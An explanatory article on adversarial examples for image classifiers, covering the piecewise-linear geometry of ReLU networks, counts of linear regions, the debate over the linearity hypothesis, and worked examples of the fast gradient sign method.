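# The Piecewise-Linear Structure of ReLU Networks and Adversarial Examples

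## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual illustrations are photographs. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) show a picture of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner when noise too faint to see is added.

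Researchers have worked on adversarial examples since 2013 without solving the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of a set of small test photographs, but none of them once an attacker can adjust the pixels. One of the toughest networks in the paper's comparison, trained specifically to resist such attacks, labels only about 71% correctly under attack. Researchers also disagree about why the weakness exists.

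Many image classifiers consist largely of convolutions, which take weighted sums over small patches of the image, and ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of these two parts computes a function that is exactly linear inside each of many regions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave one of the oldest explanations of adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, they argued that this kind of linear behaviour is the main reason tiny changes to an image can fool a network.

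### From pixels to a loss

A digital image enters a network as a list of n numbers, so it is a point in an n-dimensional space, called the input space. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the common convention that each number is a brightness between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel in a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. Three collections of test images recur in the literature. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 numbers, a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and a photograph from ImageNet, at the usual size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

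From those n numbers the network computes one score for each class it can name. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the predicted class is the one with the highest. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a network classifies images as pig, airliner or cat, and assigns one picture the logits 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because softmax preserves the order of the logits, an attacker who wants a wrong label has to change which logit is largest.

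The loss measures how badly the network did on one labelled image. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The loss here is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4, if the picture is a pig, and about 2.4 if it is a cat. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until the average loss over many labelled images is low. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can use the same method to adjust the image instead, holding the weights fixed, until the loss is high.

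To do so, the attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value, which can be read from the input gradient. This is a list of n rates, one for each number in the image, and each rate is how fast the loss changes as that number alone changes. If the third entry is 5, then raising the third pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. The result is approximate because the gradient gives the exact rate of change only at the image itself. How quickly the approximation worsens with distance from the image must be measured.

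Backpropagation finds the gradient by running the network forward once, storing the intermediate results, and then applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to the image. A single backward pass gives all n rates, whereas nudging each pixel value in turn and rerunning the network would take more than 150,000 runs for one ImageNet photograph. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the computation needed as less than six times that of evaluating the function once, and typically two or three times; the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives it as four to five times. Neither multiple depends on the size of the image, and the main drawback is the memory needed for the stored results. Network trainers already use backpropagation to adjust the weights, so an attacker who has the network can get the input gradient with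 almost no extra work.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. In the example above, the network classifies images on one side as "pig" and those on the other as "airliner". The original image's "pig" logit is 1 higher than its "airliner" logit, and an attack succeeds when it moves the image far enough to eliminate that difference.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

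An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of n changes, to the image x to get x + δ. The perturbation is adversarial if the network's top class for x + δ differs from the correct class of x and the size of δ does not exceed a limit ε, the attacker's budget. Salvatore and colleagues state both conditions formally.

The size of a perturbation can be measured in several ways. The max norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image of three numbers and the perturbation (0.01, −0.02, 0.02), the max norm is 0.02 and the Euclidean norm is √0.0009 = 0.03.

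The choice of norm matters much more for an image with 150,528 values than for a vector with three. Adding 0.01 to every value of an ImageNet photograph produces a change with a max norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of about 3.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in both norms. The first change is a hundred times smaller than the second by the max norm, but almost four times larger by the Euclidean norm. Budgets stated in different norms therefore cannot be compared directly. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is a max norm of 8/255, roughly 0.03, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

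Researchers use both norms to approximate whether a person would see a difference. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the network still labels correctly. The true robust accuracy may be lower, since a better attack might change some of those labels.

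Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, from a black-box attacker, who has little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient directly. One black-box method is to train a substitute network, make perturbations against it, and then try them on the real target. If a perturbation works there too, researchers say that it transfers. Most real attackers have less than full knowledge, but assuming full knowledge lets researchers test a network against the worst case.

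The best-known defence is adversarial training, which teaches the network to label perturbed training images correctly. The trainer computes new perturbations as the weights change, because those that worked against earlier weights may no longer work.

### The discovery and the first two explanations

People had been evading simple classifiers for years before anyone tried it on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the practice to spam filters in the mid-2000s. Those filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Attackers evaded them by finding the words with the largest weights, then disguising the incriminating ones or adding innocent ones. Researchers knew of this weakness well before 2010, and the hope grew that nonlinear classifiers would not share it. In 2013, results from Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov seemed to support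 that hope. Their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they attributed the low rate to the detector's nonlinearity.

Biggio and Roli argue that the earlier researchers were wrong because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for the detector it faced. Biggio and other colleagues followed the gradient of the nonlinear classifier and evaded both nonlinear detectors and neural networks.

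Christian Szegedy made the same discovery while working on image recognition. In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, he says that he found his examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years, until a colleague proposed a joint paper on assorted oddities of neural networks. That paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), gave adversarial examples their name. *Intriguing properties* used a standard optimisation routine to search for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen label. One figure shows a row of unrelated photographs, each with a change that a viewer can hardly see, and the network labels every altered version an ostrich. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both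 attack and defence.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples exist because a deep network, being highly nonlinear, has rare "pockets" scattered through its input space where its answers are wrong. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. Such pockets would explain how a network could do well on ordinary test images, which would almost never land in one, while a search could find one next to nearly every image.

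A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, reversed this diagnosis. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a score.

### Three claims about linearity

Someone who says that neural networks are "too linear" may have any of three claims in mind.

1. The networks are piecewise linear. The input space of a network of convolutions and ReLUs divides into regions, and inside each region the logits follow a single formula Ax + b, with A a fixed table of numbers and b a fixed list. This is a mathematical fact about how such networks work.
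2. The networks are close to linear over the distance an attack travels. An attack may cross many regions on its way, and what matters is how much the formula changes between one end of the journey and the other. Only measurement can settle this, and the answer may differ between networks, between images and between budgets.
3. The networks are vulnerable because of this near-linearity. This is a claim about causes, and researchers dispute it.

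Local linearity, piecewise linearity and vulnerability to adversarial examples are distinct, though easy to confuse. Mądry and colleagues go in a few lines from the remark that deep networks are "sometimes thought to be locally linear" to the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and then to the hypothesis that linear perturbations drive adversarial examples, but none of these claims follows from the one before. A sawtooth curve with teeth 0.001 wide is piecewise linear, yet its slope at one point doesn't help predict its height 0.01 away. A smooth curve with no straight pieces may be almost straight over the same distance. Goodfellow and colleagues considered such functions too, and counted networks of sigmoid units, which follow a smooth S-shaped curve, among those that behave too linearly. Near-linearity also doesn't make a function fragile by itself. A straight line with a very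 gentle slope barely responds to a small change in its input, so anyone who blames linearity also has to show that the slopes are steep enough, or the small effects numerous enough, to produce adversarial examples.

Researchers still disagree about whether linearity causes adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the linearity hypothesis "appears to be true". Ten years later, Salvatore and colleagues list it as one theory among many and object that it does not easily explain why attacks in many small steps beat attacks in one large step. They argue that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has far too many dimensions, and so passes close to every image. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect instead that adversarial examples arise because networks pack more features into their units than the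 units can keep separate.

### Two senses of "not random"

Papers often describe adversarial perturbations as non-random, which can mean two things, and Szegedy and colleagues use both senses. In their introduction, they refer to an "imperceptible non-random perturbation", meaning one found by a search. In their abstract, they write that the nature of the perturbations is "not a random artifact of learning", because the same perturbation can also fool a network trained on a different subset of the data.

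In the first sense, direction matters because the damage depends on which pixel values go up, which go down, and in what proportion. If random noise of the same size replaces an adversarial perturbation, the network will usually still give the right answer. This claim is about one network, and we can test it by comparing attacks with noise.

In the second sense, the perturbation reflects something that separately trained networks have in common. The test is whether a perturbation made for one network transfers to another, and it often does, even when the second network was trained from different starting weights or on different images. The pocket theory looks weakest here because, as Goodfellow and colleagues objected, there is no obvious reason why several extremely nonlinear functions should go wrong at the same points and in the same way.

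An adversarial perturbation could do more harm than random noise without transferring to other networks, as would happen if each network had its own set of harmful directions. Perturbations could also transfer without their direction mattering, if networks were so brittle that almost any noise broke them. A high transfer rate therefore means little without a test of random noise of the same size on the second network.

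## Why networks of convolutions and ReLUs are piecewise linear

A convolution layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a bias. A ReLU layer also multiplies its input by a matrix, but that matrix depends on which units are on. Combining the layers gives a single formula, Ax + b, which holds for every image that turns on the same units.

### A convolution is a matrix

Take a strip of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, and the filter (1, −1). The convolution slides the filter along the strip and computes a weighted sum at each stop, which gives x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄. Multiplying the four pixels by this 3 × 4 matrix gives the same three numbers:

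```
[ 1  −1   0   0 ]
[ 0   1  −1   0 ]
[ 0   0   1  −1 ]
```

Each row holds the same two weights, shifted one place to the right. Real images have two dimensions and three colours, and real layers have dozens of filters, but every output is still a weighted sum of input numbers, so the layer is still one matrix acting on the image written out as a list. For a 3 × 3 filter on a CIFAR-10 photograph, each row of the matrix has 3,072 entries, at most 27 of them nonzero. Software doesn't build this matrix because almost all its entries would be zero.

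Most layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each output, so they compute Wx + b. Mathematicians call such a function affine and reserve "linear" for the case where b is zero. Neural network researchers usually call both linear.

A stack of convolutions with nothing between them collapses into one layer, because

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Consecutive convolutions are equivalent to a single convolution unless there is a nonlinearity between them. For example, applying the filter (1, −1) twice gives x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ as the first output, which is the same as applying the filter (1, −2, 1) once.

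### A ReLU layer is a matrix of zeros and ones

Suppose the four pixels are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The convolution produces 0.7, −0.4 and 0.1, and the ReLUs turn these into 0.7, 0 and 0.1. Multiplying by the diagonal matrix D with 1, 0, 1 on its diagonal has the same effect: it keeps the first and third numbers and deletes the second. The list (1, 0, 1) is the activation pattern, the record of which units are on. (A unit whose input is exactly zero outputs zero either way, and counts as off.)

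D depends on the image. If the second pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the second difference becomes 0.1, the second unit turns on, and D changes. If the second pixel rises only to 0.3, no difference changes sign and D stays the same.

Now take a network with two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. For a given image it computes

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Aₓx + bₓ, with

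Aₓ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

bₓ = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expansion for any number of layers. The subscript x indicates that A and b depend on the image, but they do so only through the activation pattern. Without that restriction, the formula would not show that the network is piecewise linear. For example, x² can also be written as a multiplier that depends on x, times x, but it is not linear on any interval because the multiplier changes whenever x does. The diagonal entries of D₁ and D₂ can only be 0 or 1, so they don't change until some unit switches.

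Aₓ has one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes a row without multiplying the large matrices together.

### Pooling, batch normalisation and residual connections

Practical image classifiers contain a few other parts, and the usual ones fit the same scheme.

Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest number in each small window. For a window holding 0.3 and 0.8, this amounts to multiplying by the row (0, 1) as long as the second number is larger. The activation pattern must therefore include which entry is largest in each window as well as which units are on. Max-pooling can also be built from ReLUs, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Average-pooling is simpler because it is a weighted sum with fixed weights.

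Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. During training, it subtracts the mean of these numbers over the current batch of images and divides by their standard deviation, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time, it uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ instead, and maps each input z to γ(z − μ)/σ + β, where μ, σ, γ and β are constants. For example, if μ = 2, σ = 4, γ = 2 and β = 3, the output is 0.5z + 2. The layer is therefore affine when someone attacks the finished network.

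A residual connection adds a block's input to its output. If the block computes Ax + b in some region, the sum is the affine function (A + I)x + b, where I is the identity matrix.

Leaky ReLU units multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so the diagonal has that constant where a ReLU would put a zero. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) states the general rule behind all these cases, which is that feeding one piecewise-linear function into another gives a piecewise-linear function. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) use this rule in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* to find every piece that a network uses along a straight line between two images. They pass the line through convolution, ReLU, max-pooling and batch normalisation one layer at a time.

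### A network with two inputs

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to work out completely:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

The first unit switches between inactive and active at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second at the line x₁ = x₂. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four regions.

| h₁ | h₂ | Where | f | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
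| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | (1, 3) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | (−1, 1) |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |

At the point (1, 0.5), both units are on and each outputs 0.5, so f = 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The formula in the first row also gives 1 + 3 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5.

That formula is exact as long as both units stay on. When x₂ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the formula gives 0.8, which is what the network computes. When x₂ rises to 1.5, the formula gives 3.5 but the network computes 3, because the second unit turns off at x₂ = 1 and the slope in the x₂ direction drops from 3 to 2. Extrapolating from the gradient at (1, 0.5) therefore overestimates the rise in f as 3 instead of 2.5. The second claim about linearity is that such errors stay small over the distance an attack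 moves the input.

### Regions, edges and decision boundaries

Each region defined by an activation pattern is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove this one layer at a time. Requiring a first-layer unit to be on, or off, restricts x to one side of a flat surface, as the table shows for two units. Once the whole first-layer pattern is fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of x, so each second-layer unit adds another condition of the same kind, and the same argument applies to later layers. Because each unit adds at most one flat boundary, the region is a convex polyhedron, though it may extend to infinity. If an original image and its perturbed version share an activation pattern, every image on the straight line between them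 shares it too, so the formula at the original image is exact along the whole line.

The matrix A is constant inside a region, so the gradient of every logit is too. The logits are continuous across an edge, because a unit's output approaches zero as it nears the point of turning off, but the gradient jumps. In the example, it changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2) as the point crosses the line x₁ = x₂. The difference, (1, −1), is perpendicular to that line. In general, when a single unit switches, the gradient changes only in the direction perpendicular to the edge, because the formulas for the two regions agree everywhere on the edge and so have the same slopes along it.

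The decision boundary consists of flat pieces for a similar reason. In each region, the difference between two logits is an affine function of x, and the points where an affine function equals zero form a flat surface (unless the two logits have identical formulas there). Suppose f in the example is the logit for "pig" and the logit for "airliner" is always 1. Where both units are on, the boundary is the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 3. Where only h₁ is on, it is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The two lines meet in a corner at (0.75, 0.75). The other two regions contain no boundary because f is never positive there.

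The edges of deeper units bend in the same way. If f − 1 were the input to a further ReLU, that unit would switch between off and on along the same bent line. First-layer edges are straight across the whole input space, while later edges can bend wherever they meet an edge from an earlier layer. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that these later edges can also cross themselves or split into separate parts.

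They also prove that the regions of a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the previous layer, have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs. This limit holds for any width or depth, and for all but a negligible set of weights. It is four neighbours for a network with two inputs and 6,144 for one that reads CIFAR-10 photographs.

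A linear region is a connected set on which the network computes a single formula, and it can contain several activation patterns. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ when both are positive, and zero otherwise. The set where it equals zero is a non-convex L shape covered by several patterns. Hanin and Rolnick show that such cases are the exception and that the number of regions is usually close to the number of activation patterns. But *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, and traces minor flaws in earlier papers to confusion between them. One of its examples, a network with six hidden units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

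### How many regions there are

N units can be on or off in 2ᴺ combinations, so a network has at most 2ᴺ regions. Even for a toy network with three layers of 32 units, that is about 8 × 10²⁸. Most of these combinations are impossible when the network has only two inputs. If all 96 units were in a single layer, for example, each would divide the plane along a line, and 96 lines can cut a plane into at most 4,657 regions.

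Arranging the units in three layers makes the maximum number of regions much larger. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains why by comparing a layer to folding paper. The function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane twice, stacking its four quarters. Any edge the next layer draws on the folded sheet appears four times when the sheet is unfolded. ReLUs can build such folds, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and more units can make finer folds. With two inputs, a layer of 32 units can stack 256 copies of a square. Two such layers make 65,536 copies, and the third layer can cut each copy into 529 parts. With suitable weights, the toy network therefore has at least 34,668,544 regions. In general, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers.

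Montúfar and colleagues claimed only that a network can do this with well-chosen weights. Small errors in the weights don't destroy the regions, so the chance of getting such a network at random isn't zero, but it may be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick studied what networks usually do and found that depth hardly affects the number of regions. For random starting weights, they proved an upper limit on the average number of regions per unit of volume that depends on the number of units and inputs but not on the number of layers. They estimate the total at about Nᵈ/d! for N units and d inputs. For the toy network, that is 96²/2 = 4,608, which is close to the maximum for a single layer and thousands of times below what folding could achieve.

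The reason is that folding takes coordination. To create many regions, a typical unit must switch on and off repeatedly as the network's input moves, so its pre-activation must keep crossing zero. That requires either very steep gradients or thresholds placed exactly where the oscillations are. Random weights provide neither, and Hanin and Rolnick think that ordinary training has difficulty finding them too. In their experiments on MNIST digits, the number of regions in a flat slice through the input space fell slightly at first, then recovered, but never grew sharply. Even when they scrambled the labels, so that the network had to memorise them, the count changed only by a small factor.

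The same contrast appears when counting pieces along a straight line. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a line can pass through at most 33 × 33 × 33 = 35,937 pieces in the toy network. Hanin and Rolnick predict about 96, one per unit, and the averages they measured on lines through MNIST digits stayed close to their prediction throughout training.

Two cautions apply when extending this result to image classifiers. First, the theorem assumes that every weight can differ from every other, whereas a convolution reuses the same few weights across the image. Hanin and Rolnick believe that similar results hold for convolutional networks, but they did not check the details. Second, "surprisingly few" describes networks with few inputs. When a network has no more units than inputs, their limit is again 2ᴺ, where N is the number of units. For example, a single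 layer of 96 units with random weights, reading the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, has all 2⁹⁶ regions, while the dataset has only 70,000 digits. The total is therefore uninformative for images, and it is more useful to count regions locally, along a line, in a slice, or close to real data.

Qi and colleagues trained the three-layer toy network on random points with random labels and counted the linear regions that touched a square around the origin. There were about 1,150 before training (lower than 4,608 at least partly because the square covers only part of the plane). The count rose to about 4,200 with 500 training points, but only to about 1,900 with 2,000 points. With 10,000 points it fell to 41, and the network failed to form a usable decision boundary. In a similar earlier experiment, Hanin and Rolnick found that the count rose with the amount the network had to memorise, except in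 the hardest case, where training failed. A low count can therefore mean either that the task was easy or that it was too hard for the network to learn.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the linear regions in slices of input space, each a patch of the plane through three real images from different classes. They compared seven training methods, some of which don't use labels, on small networks. The counts ranged from 3,653 to 12,817 for MNIST and from 8,080 to 78,178 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The ordinary classifier had the most regions on both datasets. The regions had about 3.5 sides on average, which fits the limit Gaines and Bi proved, because a network restricted to a plane is a network with two inputs, whose regions have at most four neighbours on average.

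*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Humayun and colleagues that regions also move late in training, away from the training images and towards the decision boundary. If this holds for a given classifier, an attack would start where there are relatively few edges and meet more as it approached the boundary. Instead of counting regions, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines "local complexity" as the average density of edges over a dataset.

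All these exact counts come from networks that are tiny compared with those used for image recognition. In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) counted regions in networks with two inputs but didn't attempt it for their ImageNet classifiers, where they describe enumeration as typically difficult in practice. Stargalla and colleagues explain that this is partly because, even with one hidden layer, no fast method can count the regions exactly unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

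Even an exact count of regions would not settle the second claim about linearity, because it doesn't measure how much the formula changes from one region to the next. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, cite measurements by Gamba and colleagues showing that many regions in trained networks have formulas similar to those around them. They used this redundancy to simplify networks that model chemical plants, removing or merging units to reduce the number of regions. On their largest problem, computing time fell by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. The example network above bends sharply between its four regions, but a network with 10,000 regions would be almost linear if A were nearly the same in all of them.

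### What is not piecewise linear

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, but its probabilities and cross-entropy loss are not, because softmax uses exponentials. Inside a region, the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the rows of A. Each row's weight is the probability of its class, with 1 subtracted for the correct class, so the weights change with the image. With two classes, the gradient is the probability of the wrong class times the difference between the wrong class's row and the correct class's row, so only its length changes within the region. With more classes, its direction can change too. The decision boundary depends only on the logits, so it is still made of flat pieces.

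Several common components have no linear regions at all:

- **Sigmoid units** and the similar tanh units have no straight stretch.
- **GELU units** multiply their input z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. They turn 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, where a ReLU gives 1 and 0. A GELU layer also acts as a diagonal matrix, but the entries can take any value between 0 and 1 and vary with every change in the image.
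- **Gated units**, common in recent language models, multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.
- **Attention** compares parts of the input by multiplying vectors computed from them, passes the results through softmax, and uses them to average yet more vectors computed from the input.
- **Layer normalisation** looks like batch normalisation but divides by the standard deviation of the numbers inside the network for the current input, at test time as well as in training. Before the final rescaling, its outputs always form a vector of the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and a function made of flat pieces can't follow a sphere.

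Transformers are built around attention, and most current ones also use layer normalisation and GELU or gated units. Replacing those units with ReLUs would not make a transformer piecewise linear, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear either. The theory applies to three of the four ImageNet classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained (VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), which are convolutional networks with ReLUs. The fourth, the image transformer ViT-B/16, uses smooth units, and they treat it as outside the theory. Some newer convolutional networks also use GELUs and layer normalisation, so not all convolutional networks are piecewise linear.

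In the talk *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) showed a slide headed "Modern deep nets are very piecewise linear". It listed ReLUs, maxout units (which output the largest of several weighted sums), carefully tuned sigmoids and LSTMs, which are sequence networks with many sigmoid gates. Of these, only ReLUs and maxout units are piecewise linear. Sigmoids and LSTMs fit the heading only in the looser sense in which Goodfellow and his co-authors had already called sigmoid networks too linear. The linear explanation of adversarial examples requires only this looser sense, so it could hold even for a transformer that has no linear regions.

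## The argument that linearity causes adversarial examples

Goodfellow and colleagues began with linear classifiers, for which they could work out the most damaging perturbation exactly. They then argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same kind of perturbation to fool them.

### Many small changes to one score

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the limited precision of digital images. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so it can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. The paper argues that a sensible classifier should not change its answer because of differences that a camera or file format would discard, and it therefore limits perturbations by the max norm.

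A linear classifier can break this rule. Its score, w·x, is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score becomes w·x + w·δ. Suppose the attacker wants a higher score and may change each pixel value by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, or δ = ε sign(w) for short. Every pixel then pushes the score up by ε times the size of its weight, and the total rise is

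w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and m is their average.

Karpathy (2015), in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, gives an example with the ten-number input (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1). Every weight is 1 or −1, and the score is −3, which corresponds to a 5% probability of class 1. Adding 0.5 to each number whose weight is 1 and subtracting 0.5 from each number whose weight is −1 raises the score by 10 × 0.5 = 5. The new score is 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of class 1.

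An attacker can change 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph. If the average weight is 0.001 and the budget is 0.007 per pixel, the score changes by 0.007 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.05. That would be enough to reverse the earlier decision between "pig" and "airliner", where the logits differed by 1. (When two classes are compared, w is the difference between their weight vectors.) The effect grows with n, so with the same average weight and budget, the change would be about 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.005 for an MNIST digit.

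Goodfellow and his co-authors compared this to "accidental steganography". Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even if the picture contains much stronger signals that do not.

Whether a given change flips the label depends on how far the score was from the threshold. For a two-class linear classifier with bias b, the attacker needs a budget of just over |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. The figure of 1.05 concerns only the denominator, and it assumes that the average weight doesn't change as images get larger. Both points became important in the later debate.

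### From linear models to deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, so the argument also needs the premise that they behave almost linearly. Goodfellow and his co-authors base this premise on how researchers design networks. Researchers deliberately make ReLU units, maxout units and LSTMs behave in very linear ways because this makes them easier to train. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so it passes the gradient back to earlier layers undiminished. A sigmoid unit flattens out for large inputs, where its gradient is close to zero and training stalls. Researchers therefore tune sigmoid networks to keep the units mostly in the middle of the curve, which is nearly straight. If all these networks behave almost linearly, the easily computed perturbation that fools a linear model should damage them too.

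This premise is weaker than the arithmetic before it, because it infers the behaviour of a whole network from the design of single units. Layers of nearly linear units can still produce a function that bends sharply, as the folding constructions in the previous section show. Goodfellow claimed that trained networks don't bend much in practice. ML Compiled's *Adversarial examples* quotes him as saying that the linear pieces with a noticeable slope are "much bigger than we expected".

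In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow lists the belief that deep learning is especially vulnerable to adversarial examples as a common misconception. A linear classifier can't stay constant around each training image and still give different images different scores. A network with a hidden layer can do both if the layer is large enough, because it can approximate any reasonable function. On this view, deep networks could resist small perturbations, but ordinary training doesn't require this, and the units that make training easy also make nearly linear solutions more likely.

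### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector w for the attacker to read off, but the input gradient can take its place. Let L be the loss and g its gradient at the image x. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The attacker can't change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than ε. This is the same problem as before with g instead of w, and it has the same solution:

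δ = ε sign(g).

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and his co-authors named this attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it is fast because it takes only one backward pass and one step. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the corresponding step for other norms. Under a Euclidean budget, the best step is g scaled to length ε, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g.

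Logistic regression puts a single linear score through a sigmoid to choose between two classes. The gradient of its loss with respect to the input always points along the weight vector w or directly against it, so FGSM achieves the largest increase in loss possible within the max-norm budget. For a deep network, how close FGSM comes to that maximum depends on how accurate the linear approximation of the loss is.

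FGSM can be applied to the two-input network from the previous section. Suppose f = 2h₁ − h₂ is now the score for "pig" minus the score for "airliner", so the network classifies an input as "pig" when f is positive. At the point (1, 0.5), f is 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 3). The loss for a true pig rises as f falls, so FGSM lowers both inputs by ε, which should reduce f by ε + 3ε = 4ε. With ε = 0.125, the input moves to (0.875, 0.375), where h₁ = 0.25 and h₂ = 0.5. Because both units stay on, f falls by exactly the predicted 0.5, to 0. A slightly larger step would change the classification to "airliner".

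FGSM moves both inputs by the same amount, although the second affects the output three times as much. This step is the most effective one under a max-norm limit, but it isn't the shortest way to the decision boundary in Euclidean distance. Its length is about 0.177, whereas a step proportional to the gradient reaches the boundary at (0.95, 0.35) after 0.158.

### The first error rates

Goodfellow and his co-authors tried FGSM on several kinds of classifier:

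| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% |
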